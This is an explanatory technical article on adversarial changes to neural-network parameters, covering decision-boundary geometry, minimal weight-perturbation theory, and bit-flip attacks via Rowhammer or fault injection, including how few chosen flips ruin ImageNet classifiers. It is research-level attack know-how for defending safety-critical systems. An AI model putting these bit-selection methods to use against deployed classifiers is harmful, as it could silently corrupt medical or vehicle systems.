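# Adversarial changes to model parameters and the fragility of opaque classifiers in safety-critical use

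## Classifiers, parameters and opacity

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph of a mole "malignant" or "benign", or a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers choose the general form of the network, and a training procedure sets its many adjustable numbers, called parameters, from labelled examples. No one writes the classification rules by hand. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make such a system fail and how to prevent it. An attacker can make a small, chosen change to the input, or leave the input alone and change the classifier's parameters. Research on altered inputs is older and much larger than research on altered parameters, which began in earnest around 2017.

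### From an input to a class

The stored numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, sums the results and adds another parameter, the bias. It then passes each sum through a simple fixed function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function between layers, any stack of them would reduce to a single weighted sum.

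The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) gives as exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the prediction.

An invented classifier, small enough to work by hand, shows the remaining terms. It has a single layer and sorts moles by two measurements, a width x₁ and an irregularity of the border x₂:

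- malignant logit = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4
- benign logit = x₁ + x₂

The classifier has six parameters, counting the benign bias of zero. For a mole with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1.4, the malignant logit is 3.3 and the benign logit is 2.9, so the classifier predicts "malignant" with a softmax probability of about 60%. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the mole really is malignant, the margin is 0.4. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

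The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two classes tie for the highest logit. In the mole example, it is the straight line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. A single score is enough to decide between two classes. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) uses the score w·x + b for linear classifiers, with the threshold at zero. For the moles, w is (2, 1) and b is −4. A deep network's boundary is bent and lies in a space with one dimension for each number in the input.

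### Changing the input, changing the parameters

Lowering both measurements of the mole by 0.15 changes the logits to 2.55 and 2.60, which flips the prediction to "benign". This is an input perturbation, and it moves the mole across the decision boundary. With the original measurements, lowering a single parameter, the 3 in the malignant logit, to 2.7 changes the logits to 2.85 and 2.90. The prediction is again "benign", with the same margin of −0.05. This is a parameter perturbation, which shifts the boundary past the mole.

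Both changes cause the same error, but the altered input causes it on only one mole. The altered parameter stays in place for every later patient and changes the class of each mole that lies between the old line and the new one, 1.7x₁ + x₂ = 4. Checking the measurements would not reveal the problem, because they are correct. The contrast is less sharp for the "universal" input perturbations researchers have built, which cause errors on most images, although the attacker still has to add the perturbation to each image.

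### What an attacker must have

To attack a classifier by perturbing its input, an attacker must find an alteration that works and get the altered input to the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

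An attacker who can read the parameters can search easily by computing the gradient. The gradient records how fast the score rises or falls as each input number changes, so the attacker can use it to lower the score. But queries alone are often enough, because recent methods can estimate how to change the input from the classifier's answers. According to NIST, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries. In Biggio and colleagues' limited-knowledge scenario, the attacker instead collects similar data, labels it by querying the target where possible, trains a substitute classifier and attacks the substitute, hoping that the same input will fool the original.

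A parameter perturbation requires access that is harder to get, because the attacker must be able to write to the stored numbers. A supplier who handles the model before delivery has this access, and sometimes a stranger does too. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes the usual threat model, in which the attacker is an ordinary user without special privileges whose program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's. That program can exploit Rowhammer, a memory fault in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits (stored binary digits) in nearby rows. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists other means, including disturbances of the supply voltage or clock, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, and allows that hardware faults can cause the same damage without an attacker.

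An attacker who can change a model's parameters may not know which changes to make. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a blind one, who does not know where in the model a flip will land. Knowledge of the model lets the surgical attacker choose between a slight loss of accuracy, a collapse, and the misclassification of one particular input, but gives the blind attacker almost no advantage. The search procedure in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) needs the weights, their gradients and a batch of 128 or 256 images, though not the training data.

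It is fairly realistic to assume that an attacker has read the weights if the victim has deployed a popular open-source model, but attackers may no longer need to read them. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models on a real machine, knowing the architecture but none of the parameter values. They brought each model's median accuracy to within 2.2% of random guessing. The attack still required a shared machine and memory with cells that flip.

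### History

Attacks on inputs predate deep networks. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies of spam filters built on linear classifiers. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based attacks also defeat neural networks. Biggio's group tested the detection of malicious PDF files. The other group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), studied images and coined the term "adversarial examples". When random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, about half the classifications were still correct. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth that size left none correct. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster method and attributed the weakness to the networks' linear nature. Defences have had a poor record since, and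 a single later paper circumvented thirteen of them. The approaches that NIST considers resilient, such as training on adversarial examples, reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

Researchers worried less about stored parameters at first. Rakin and colleagues suggest this was because networks were thought to tolerate changes to their weights and ran on large computers with built-in checks on stored data. Then engineers began to compress networks to fit phones and small devices, which often lack those checks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, proposed the first attacks, one that altered a single bias and one that used gradients to find a small set of changes, but they tried neither on real hardware. In 2018, Breier and colleagues fired a laser at a microcontroller to make it skip instructions, which could force a ReLU to output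 zero. This disrupted the computation without changing the stored weights. They only simulated the effect on a full digit classifier, where the attacker had to disturb at least half the neurons in a layer for a reasonable chance of success. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) presented a method that looks for the smallest parameter changes that would make a network misclassify chosen images without affecting how it classifies others. The same year, the Rakin and Hong groups showed that a few flipped bits, sometimes only one, could ruin a classifier.

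### Three senses of opacity

None of these attacks requires understanding how the classifier reaches its answers. A gradient is calculated mechanically, by the same rule for six parameters or a billion. People who want to check a model have no equally mechanical procedure, a difficulty usually called opacity. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks*, which discusses spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring.

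One source of opacity is secrecy, when a company or state withholds how a system works. Disclosure would cure it. Another is technical illiteracy. The code and parameters may be public, but most people lack the training to read them, and education or a hired expert would help. The last source is the character and scale of machine learning, which leave even experts with full access unable to understand a system. The smallest network in the experiments of Hong and colleagues has 21,840 parameters and the largest about 138 million; the largest language model that Abumandour and colleagues attacked has 3.8 billion. Anyone with the file can print every parameter and still understand little about how the model works.

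It is also hard to tell what each part of a network represents. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit inside a network, and these seemed to share a meaning, such as a rounded lower stroke. Images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units seemed just as meaningful. This is some evidence against the idea that a network can be understood one unit at a time, but it doesn't prove a general rule, because the researchers judged the images by eye and the networks are now old.

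The three senses of opacity do not always occur together. A model whose weights anyone can download may still be impossible to follow, while a bank's unpublished scoring rule may be only three simple lines. The three senses also affect security differently. Secrecy can hamper attackers, but it also shuts out independent checkers. Complexity makes checking harder and may barely hinder an attacker who can compute gradients. The term "opaque model", used without qualification, means a model whose computation is too complex for people to follow well enough to predict or check it, even with full access.

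### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

One response is to avoid opaque models. An interpretable model is built so that people can follow how it reaches its output, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. The mole classifier is interpretable because a doctor could redo the sum on paper. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged people to use interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

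The alternative is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions. Many of these post-hoc explanations are attributions, also called saliency maps, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For the mole, the natural attribution multiplies each measurement by its effect on the difference between the logits. Width contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 and the border contributes 1 × 1.4 = 1.4; with the constant −4, these add up to the margin of 0.4. For a photograph, the method scores every pixel and displays the scores as a heat map. A bright patch is reassuring if it covers the mole, but not if it covers the ruler lying next to it.

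In the toy case, the attribution shows exactly how the model reaches its prediction. An attribution for a deep network may not, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others and there is more than one defensible way to divide the credit. After the parameter in the toy case changes from 3 to 2.7, width contributes 2.55 and the border 1.4. Width still ranks first, but the prediction has reversed, so even in the toy case someone who looked only at the ranking would not notice the change.

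### Safety-critical settings

A setting is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone. This depends on the use rather than the model, since the same network might sort holiday photographs or detect hazards on the road for a car. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) covers uses from pacemaker chips to aircraft collision avoidance. A credit score can do serious harm, but not of this kind, and people usually have time to contest it, which they don't have with a car's braking decision.

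Average accuracy is a poor guide in safety-critical settings. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input, which is dangerous but easy to notice, and an operator who notices can switch the system off. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs and preserves accuracy on the rest, so average accuracy can look normal while the classifier gets one kind of patient, or one road sign, wrong every time.

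Papers on these attacks tend to open with cars and medical devices but run their experiments on less critical tasks. The 19 models that Hong and colleagues tested classify handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and Breier and colleagues acknowledged that the practical consequences for an autonomous vehicle were unclear. Such experiments show that the attacks can make a benchmark classifier fail, but not how often the error would get past the other sensors, the alarms and the people on duty in a working car or clinic.

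## How a small change moves an input across the decision boundary

### The smallest change to an input

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a simple formula. The margin of a malignant mole in the earlier example is 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, which is 0.4 for the mole with measurements (1.5, 1.4). Adding a change r = (r₁, r₂) to the measurements alters the margin by w·r = 2r₁ + r₂, where w = (2, 1). Write ‖r‖ for the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all changes of the same length, the one that lowers the margin most points directly against w, and it lowers the margin by ‖w‖‖r‖. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has length

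margin / ‖w‖ = 0.4 / √5 ≈ 0.18.

That change is (−0.16, −0.08), which puts the mole at (1.34, 1.32), on the boundary. Any further step in the same direction flips the prediction. Width changes twice as much as the border measurement because its weight is twice as large.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives the same formula for any pair of classes, with w as the difference between their weight vectors. When there are more than two classes, an attacker calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and chooses the shortest. The nearest rival may not have the second-highest logit, because a class with a lower logit but very different weights can be closer. *DeepFool* (2015), by the same three researchers, describes the input as a point inside a many-sided region belonging to its class, with the smallest change running straight to the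 nearest face.

### Many small changes that add up

Overall length is only one way to measure a change. Someone looking at a photograph might miss a faint change to every pixel but notice a large change to a few, so researchers often set a limit, ε, on how much any single pixel may change. The most damaging change then shifts every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects push the score the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

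A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the average weight has size 0.01 and each number changes by ε = 0.007, which for the network GoogLeNet was the smallest step an 8-bit image could record. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically moves by about 0.03.

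Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This change is large, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

High dimension does not make the weakness inevitable. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other researchers built a linear classifier without it and found that the effect did not grow with the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the formula, because the margin is also a sum over n pixels. If the margin grows as fast as εmn, extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

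Deep networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, but its slope can change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the attack's direction crosses more regions than moving in a random one. The linear argument explains how tiny changes can add up, and attacks based on it work well, but it explains at most part of why deep networks fail.

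### The smallest change to the weights

The same calculation works for parameters if the input stays fixed and the weights change. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two numbers, the features z = (3, 4), from the layers before it. The correct class has weights (0.4, 0.2) and its rival has (0.2, 0.1), so the logits are 2 and 1 and the margin is 1.

The most efficient way to lower the correct logit is to move its weights directly against z, and the most efficient way to raise the rival's is to move its weights along z. Sharing the work equally gives the shortest total change:

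| | Correct class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Original logit | 2 | 1 |
| Change | (−0.06, −0.08) | (+0.06, +0.08) |
| New weights | (0.34, 0.12) | (0.26, 0.18) |
| New logit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Together, the four changes have length √(0.06² + 0.08² + 0.06² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.141. In general, this length is margin / (√2 ‖z‖), and ‖z‖ is 5 here. Changing only the correct class's weights would require a length of 0.2.

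An attacker who altered the features instead would have to move them a distance of 4.47, to (−1, 2). The input formula divides the margin by the size of the difference between the classes' weights, while the weight formula divides it by the size of the features. A classifier can therefore be hard to fool through its input but sensitive to changes in its weights, or the reverse.

With more features, each weight needs to change less. Suppose the layer receives 2,048 features, each with the value 1, and the margin is still 1. The two rows now contain 4,096 weights, and changing each by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, produces a tie. The total change has length 1/64, or about 0.016. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects all have the same sign and add up to the whole margin.

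### Changing a layer inside a deep network

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend this calculation to any one layer of a deep network. For a single input, the steps are:

1. Choose the logits that the altered network should produce.
2. Work backwards through the later layers to find what the chosen layer would have to output to produce them.
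3. Subtract the layer's present output. Call the difference d.
4. Find the smallest change ΔW to the layer's weights that satisfies ΔW z = d, where z is now whatever the chosen layer receives from the layers before it.

The shortest solution is ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖², which changes the weight connecting incoming number j to output i by dᵢzⱼ / ‖z‖². Its length is ‖d‖ / ‖z‖. Any other solution adds a part that has no effect on z. That part is perpendicular to ΔW, so it makes the change longer. To handle several inputs at once, Evans and Tanner put them side by side in a matrix and multiply by its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix and gives the shortest solution.

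The last-layer example fits this pattern. No layers follow, so d is the desired change in the logits, (−0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.707, and dividing by 5 gives 0.141 again.

Step 2 requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that the desired small change in the logits corresponds to some nearby change in the chosen layer's output. ReLU can break this condition because it replaces negative numbers with zero, and the original values can't be recovered. The formula still applies if all the numbers entering the later ReLUs are positive before and after the change and the layers' weights are invertible. Pooling layers also lose information, because they replace a patch of numbers with its maximum or average. Filling each patch with its pooled value produces a change that works but may be larger than necessary. For large language models, Evans and Tanner replace the later layers with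 a linear approximation and treat the result as a measure of sensitivity, not a guarantee.

The formula also depends on the logits chosen in step 1. For the last layer, moving the top two logits by half the margin each requires the smallest change. For an earlier layer, a smaller change may reach a different set of wrong logits, so the formula gives the minimum change for the chosen target, which may not be the minimum across all possible misclassifications.

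Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They used a leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. They then retrained one layer at a time to misclassify a point, using three strengths of penalty on large changes. Seven of the fifteen attempts flipped the class, all with changes larger than the predicted minimum. The closest was a change of 0.110, against a minimum of 0.104. This supports the formula well, but the network was very small and built to satisfy the formula's assumption.

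### Why changing few outputs takes only a low-rank change

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. In the worked example, both rows of the change are multiples of (3, 4), so its rank is one. The change does not affect the logits of features perpendicular to (3, 4), such as (4, −3).

Suppose an attacker wants new outputs for five images and the old outputs for all the others. The required difference d is zero for every image except those five, so the shortest exact change has at most five independent directions. Evans and Tanner prove that, in general, the rank of this change can't exceed either the number of altered inputs or the rank of all the layer's inputs taken together. A full-rank change to a layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits would have 1,000 independent directions.

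A low-rank change can still be large. If the attacker wants to tie the logits for (3, 4) but leave those for the similar features (4, 3) untouched, the change can act only on the part of (3, 4) that is perpendicular to (4, 3). This part has length 1.4 instead of 5, so the smallest change grows from 0.141 to 0.505, slightly more than the length of the four original weights taken together (0.5). If the attacker must preserve the logits for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), no change works, because (3, 4) is a linear combination of the two. A layer with many features allows more inputs to be preserved, but preserving inputs that resemble the target requires a larger change than preserving unrelated ones.

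### A bound from the margin and a Lipschitz constant

The exact formula covers one layer at a time. For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner give a more general lower bound that doesn't require inverting anything and relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for every a and b, and the smallest L that works is its Lipschitz constant. Evans and Tanner fix the input and apply this idea to changes in the parameters, whereas most research on robustness applies it to changes in the input.

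If Δθ is the combined change to all the parameters, the logits together move by at most L‖Δθ‖. To close the margin, the fall in the correct logit and the rise in the rival's must add up to the margin. The most economical way is for each to move by half, which requires the logits to move a distance of margin / √2. So any change that flips the class must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≥ margin / (√2 L).

In the last-layer example, L is 5, the length of the feature vector, so the bound is 1 / (5√2) ≈ 0.141. This equals the exact minimum because no later layers can distort the change.

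L is harder to find when more layers follow. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual upper limit for input changes, which is the product of all the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For changes to one layer's weights, a similar limit multiplies the greatest possible stretch in the later layers by the length of the vector the chosen layer receives. These limits are valid but can be far too high. For example, ten layers that can each at most double a vector's length give a limit of 1,024, even if no vector in practice is stretched by the maximum amount in every layer.

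The bound did better in a test on a ten-layer linear network, for which Evans and Tanner could calculate the combined stretch of the later layers directly. No successful change was smaller than the bound, and the bound followed the trend of the measured changes from layer to layer. They also found that the total change needed became smaller as they allowed more layers to change. Allowing extra layers to change can never raise the minimum, because an attacker can leave them as they are.

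The bound is harder to use on a realistic network. Once several layers can change, the logits contain products of weights, and no single L holds for all possible weights. Evans and Tanner therefore estimated how quickly the logits change at the trained weights. They used ResNet18, a standard image classifier they had trained to make hidden errors once someone prunes it by setting its smallest weights to zero. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated L at about 564, so no change shorter than about 0.0032 should flip the prediction. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of length 0.0020 and did not flip the prediction. It flipped only at 17%, when the change was 0.0914, almost 29 times the limit. This gap doesn't show how conservative the bound is against a deliberate attack on the weights, because pruning removes the smallest weights and does not search for the shortest harmful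 change.

The limit of 0.0032 may also be too large. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) notes, for changes to the input, that the steepest slope at one point is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The same is true for parameters. If the logits change faster somewhere near the trained weights, the true L is above 564 and the safe limit is smaller. A certificate would need an upper bound on L over the whole region the change could reach.

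### Chosen and random changes

In the example with 2,048 features, the tie depends on every weight moving in the right direction. If each weight moved by the same 0.00024 but with a random sign, the margin would typically change by only about 0.016, and half the time it would grow. Random changes would need to be about 64 times larger to threaten a margin of 1. This is because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the harmful one. With k dimensions, only about 1/√k of a random change's length typically lies along the harmful direction.

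Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise added to an input must be about √d times longer than the smallest adversarial change to cross the decision boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. This factor was about 400 for the photographs in their experiments. The result also holds for deep networks if the boundary is fairly flat near the image. They supported this assumption by plotting slices of the boundary, since its curvature is hard to measure directly.

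An attacker who can search only within a random selection of directions can still do much better than chance. Fawzi and colleagues' theory predicts that with 1% of the dimensions available, the smallest successful change is only about ten times as long as it would be with all of them. On four networks, the average measured distances were within about 10% of the theory's predictions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, made the same comparison for parameters. They measured damage as the rise in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If G is the length of the loss gradient, the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about εG. A random change is as likely to go down the slope as up it, so the effects of slope cancel on average, leaving only the effect of the loss's curvature. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Parameter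 Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) give the average rise as about ε² tr(H) / 2k, where k is the number of parameters and tr(H) / k is the average curvature. When ε is small, ε² is far smaller, so random changes do almost no damage on average.

Sun and colleagues then changed all the weights of ResNet-34, an image classifier with an accuracy of 72.5% on the ImageNet photographs. They chose the signs either at random or from the gradient:

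| Change to each weight | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, chosen signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | about 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |

Random changes can also do damage, but they had to be much larger than chosen ones. The difference in size is smaller than 1/√k would suggest for a network with millions of weights, probably because curvature matters more as the changes grow. Sun and colleagues also reduced the accuracy to 0.1% by altering only 100 weights by 1 each when they chose the weights by gradient, but the same change to 100 random weights made no difference. However, chosen changes of 0.01 to every weight barely affected an LSTM, an older type of language model.

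### From one input to a whole dataset

The size of the smallest parameter change that brings one input to the decision boundary does not determine how that change affects other inputs. Before the change that ties the logits for (3, 4), the classifier assigned every pair of positive features to the first class. Afterwards, it assigns pairs whose second feature is more than 4/3 of the first to the rival class. These pairs cover about 41% of the directions in the positive quadrant. Accuracy on a dataset may fall sharply or not at all, depending on how many such pairs it contains, but the margin and Lipschitz constant for (3, 4) do not depend on the dataset.

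Causing many errors requires a single parameter change that works for many inputs together, so the minimum changes for individual inputs cannot simply be combined. The smallest of those minimums is the least an attacker must change to cause at least one error. A small change is enough to cause many errors if the inputs' features point in similar directions, but if they conflict, the change may have to be large or may be impossible.

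Researchers therefore have to search for damaging changes over the whole dataset. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, did this for chips that store weights as electrical properties of tiny devices and calculate where the weights are stored. Writing weights to these devices is imprecise, and in their model each weight may be off by up to 0.03 even after the chip checks and corrects it. Counting correct answers gives no gradient, so they replaced the count with a smooth measure based on the logits and searched for the set of errors within this limit that does the most harm. For networks trained on digits and small photographs, they found sets that brought accuracy close to zero. The worst result in 100,000 random trials was much milder, even though the average had settled.

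In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the worst combinations of errors may be extremely rare in manufacturing. They propose a more practical standard, the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips would reach. This standard is reasonable for accidental errors, but it offers little reassurance against an attacker who can choose the combination.

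Even a search over a whole dataset covers only the inputs in it. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) bound the gap between robustness on the training examples and robustness on new data. They used their theory to design a training objective that improved both accuracy on new data and resistance to weight changes. Attacking the weights during training, without this objective, did not work well in their tests. Zhang and colleagues report that their version of such training, which averages the damage over several steps of the attack, improved both accuracy and resistance, so whether this kind of training works seems to depend on how it is done.

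## Which stored bits matter and how few are enough

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a memory fault flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The resulting change in the weight depends on the bit's position and the number format, so an attacker who relies on memory faults can't change a weight by an arbitrary amount.

### What one flip does to a number

Training usually produces 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each one has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that spell a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that spell a whole number m. Its value is

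(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2²³).

For 0.5, e is 126 (01111110 in binary) and m is zero. Single flips change it as follows:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

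The top exponent bit adds 128 to e, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. This bit is 0 in every weight with magnitude below 2, which includes almost all the weights in a trained network. The next three exponent bits are already 1 for weights with magnitudes between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to nothing, much as pruning would.

The format reserves e = 255 for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Weights from 1 up to 2 have e = 127, so flipping their top exponent bit changes e to 255. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) reports that this flip turns 1.5 into about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but it actually produces "not a number", and any sum that includes that value also becomes "not a number".

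In the shorter float16 format, which has five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps all eight exponent bits but has fewer fraction bits, so 0.5 again becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found the same pattern for faults in a language model's calculations rather than its stored weights. In float16, only flips of the top exponent bit did catastrophic damage, and bfloat16 was more vulnerable.

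Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. Engineers pick a step size for each layer, typically its largest weight divided by 127, and store every weight as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and 0.5 becomes 50, or 00110010. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit gives 50 − 128 = −78, a weight of −0.78. Flipping the next bit gives 1.14, and flipping the lowest gives 0.51. One flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, slightly more than the size of the layer's largest weight.

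### Single flips in floating-point networks

Hong and colleagues measured how often flipping a single bit is enough to damage a network. In eight small networks that classify handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping any one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Doing the same for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for VGG16 and four other ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters and tested a tenth of the images.

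In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. The figure is close to half because of ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zero. A huge positive weight produces a huge output that outweighs everything else in the layer, but a huge negative weight usually produces a negative output, which ReLU removes. The remaining network was a copy of one of the others with an activation function that lets negative numbers through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable.

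Hong and colleagues found that every damaging flip in five networks changed a 0 to a 1. Doubling the width of the layers did not change the share of parameters that were vulnerable, so a wider network has more of them to attack. For VGG16, they estimated that a random bit flip has at least a 1.3% chance of reducing accuracy by a tenth. At that rate, there is an even chance that at least one of about fifty random flips does this much damage.

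An attacker may also be able to find a model's vulnerable parameters by studying the public network it was built from. Developers often take a public network, freeze its early layers and retrain only the later ones for a new task. Hong and colleagues built classifiers for traffic signs and flowers this way. All the vulnerable parameters in the frozen layers were the same as in the public network, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers.

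### Ranking bits by gradient

Random bit flips do much less damage to networks with 8-bit weights. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in a quantized ResNet-18, its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so they designed a search for the few bits that matter.

The search starts from the loss gradient for each weight and converts it into a gradient for each bit. Suppose that raising the weight stored as 50 increases the loss at a rate of 2 per unit. Turning on the bit worth 64 steps adds 0.64 to the weight, which should raise the loss by about 1.28. Turning on the top bit would lower the weight by 1.28 and should reduce the loss by about 2.56, so the attacker leaves that bit alone. If the gradient had the opposite sign, the attacker would flip the top bit instead.

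These estimates assume that the loss keeps changing at the same rate over a large jump, which it may not. Rakin and colleagues therefore tested the candidates as well as ranking them:

1. In each layer, find the bit with the largest gradient.
2. Flip it, measure the loss on a small batch of images, and restore it.
3. Compare the layers and make permanent the flip that raised the loss most.
4. Recalculate the gradients and repeat.

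The batch needs no labels, because the search uses the undamaged network's own answers as the correct ones. On ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, the median attack needed these numbers of flips to push accuracy below 0.2%:

| Network | Bits storing the weights | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
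| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

ResNet-18 stores about 11.7 million weights in 93.5 million bits. In tests on smaller networks, storing weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference to the attack. The attack reduces accuracy to the level of guessing but no lower, because the same altered network classifies every image, whereas an input perturbation can be tailored to each one.

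Later attacks did not need real images. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, generated synthetic images to match the averages and spreads recorded in the network's normalization layers, then used the images to choose which bits to flip. Flipping four bits cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94%.

### Choosing the largest weights

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, showed that an attacker may need neither images nor a search. Their method flips the sign bits of the largest weights in a network's first ten layers. The reason for choosing the largest weights comes from research on pruning. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. After training, the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and the damage is about ½ × (2θ)² × H = 2θ²H, where H is the curvature of the loss. If the curvature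 is similar across a layer, flipping the largest weight does the most harm.

For convolutional networks, the method allows only one sign flip per kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image. Many early kernels detect edges. One sign flip can ruin an edge detector, but a second flip in the same kernel may partly cancel the first. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in an already damaged kernel reduced that loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%.

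Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet networks. Ten sign flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in over 40 of them, and network size made no clear difference. In the best-known result, two sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, but this used a stronger version of the attack, which also calculates gradients once on a random input. Choosing flips by weight size alone removed 6.6% of ResNet-50's accuracy after two flips and 51.9% after ten. The gradients don't always help. On EfficientNetV2-S, ten flips chosen by weight size removed 91% of the accuracy, while ten chosen by the gradient version removed 13%.

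Random sign flips were often harmless, even 100,000 of them, but 16 of the 48 networks lost at least half their accuracy.

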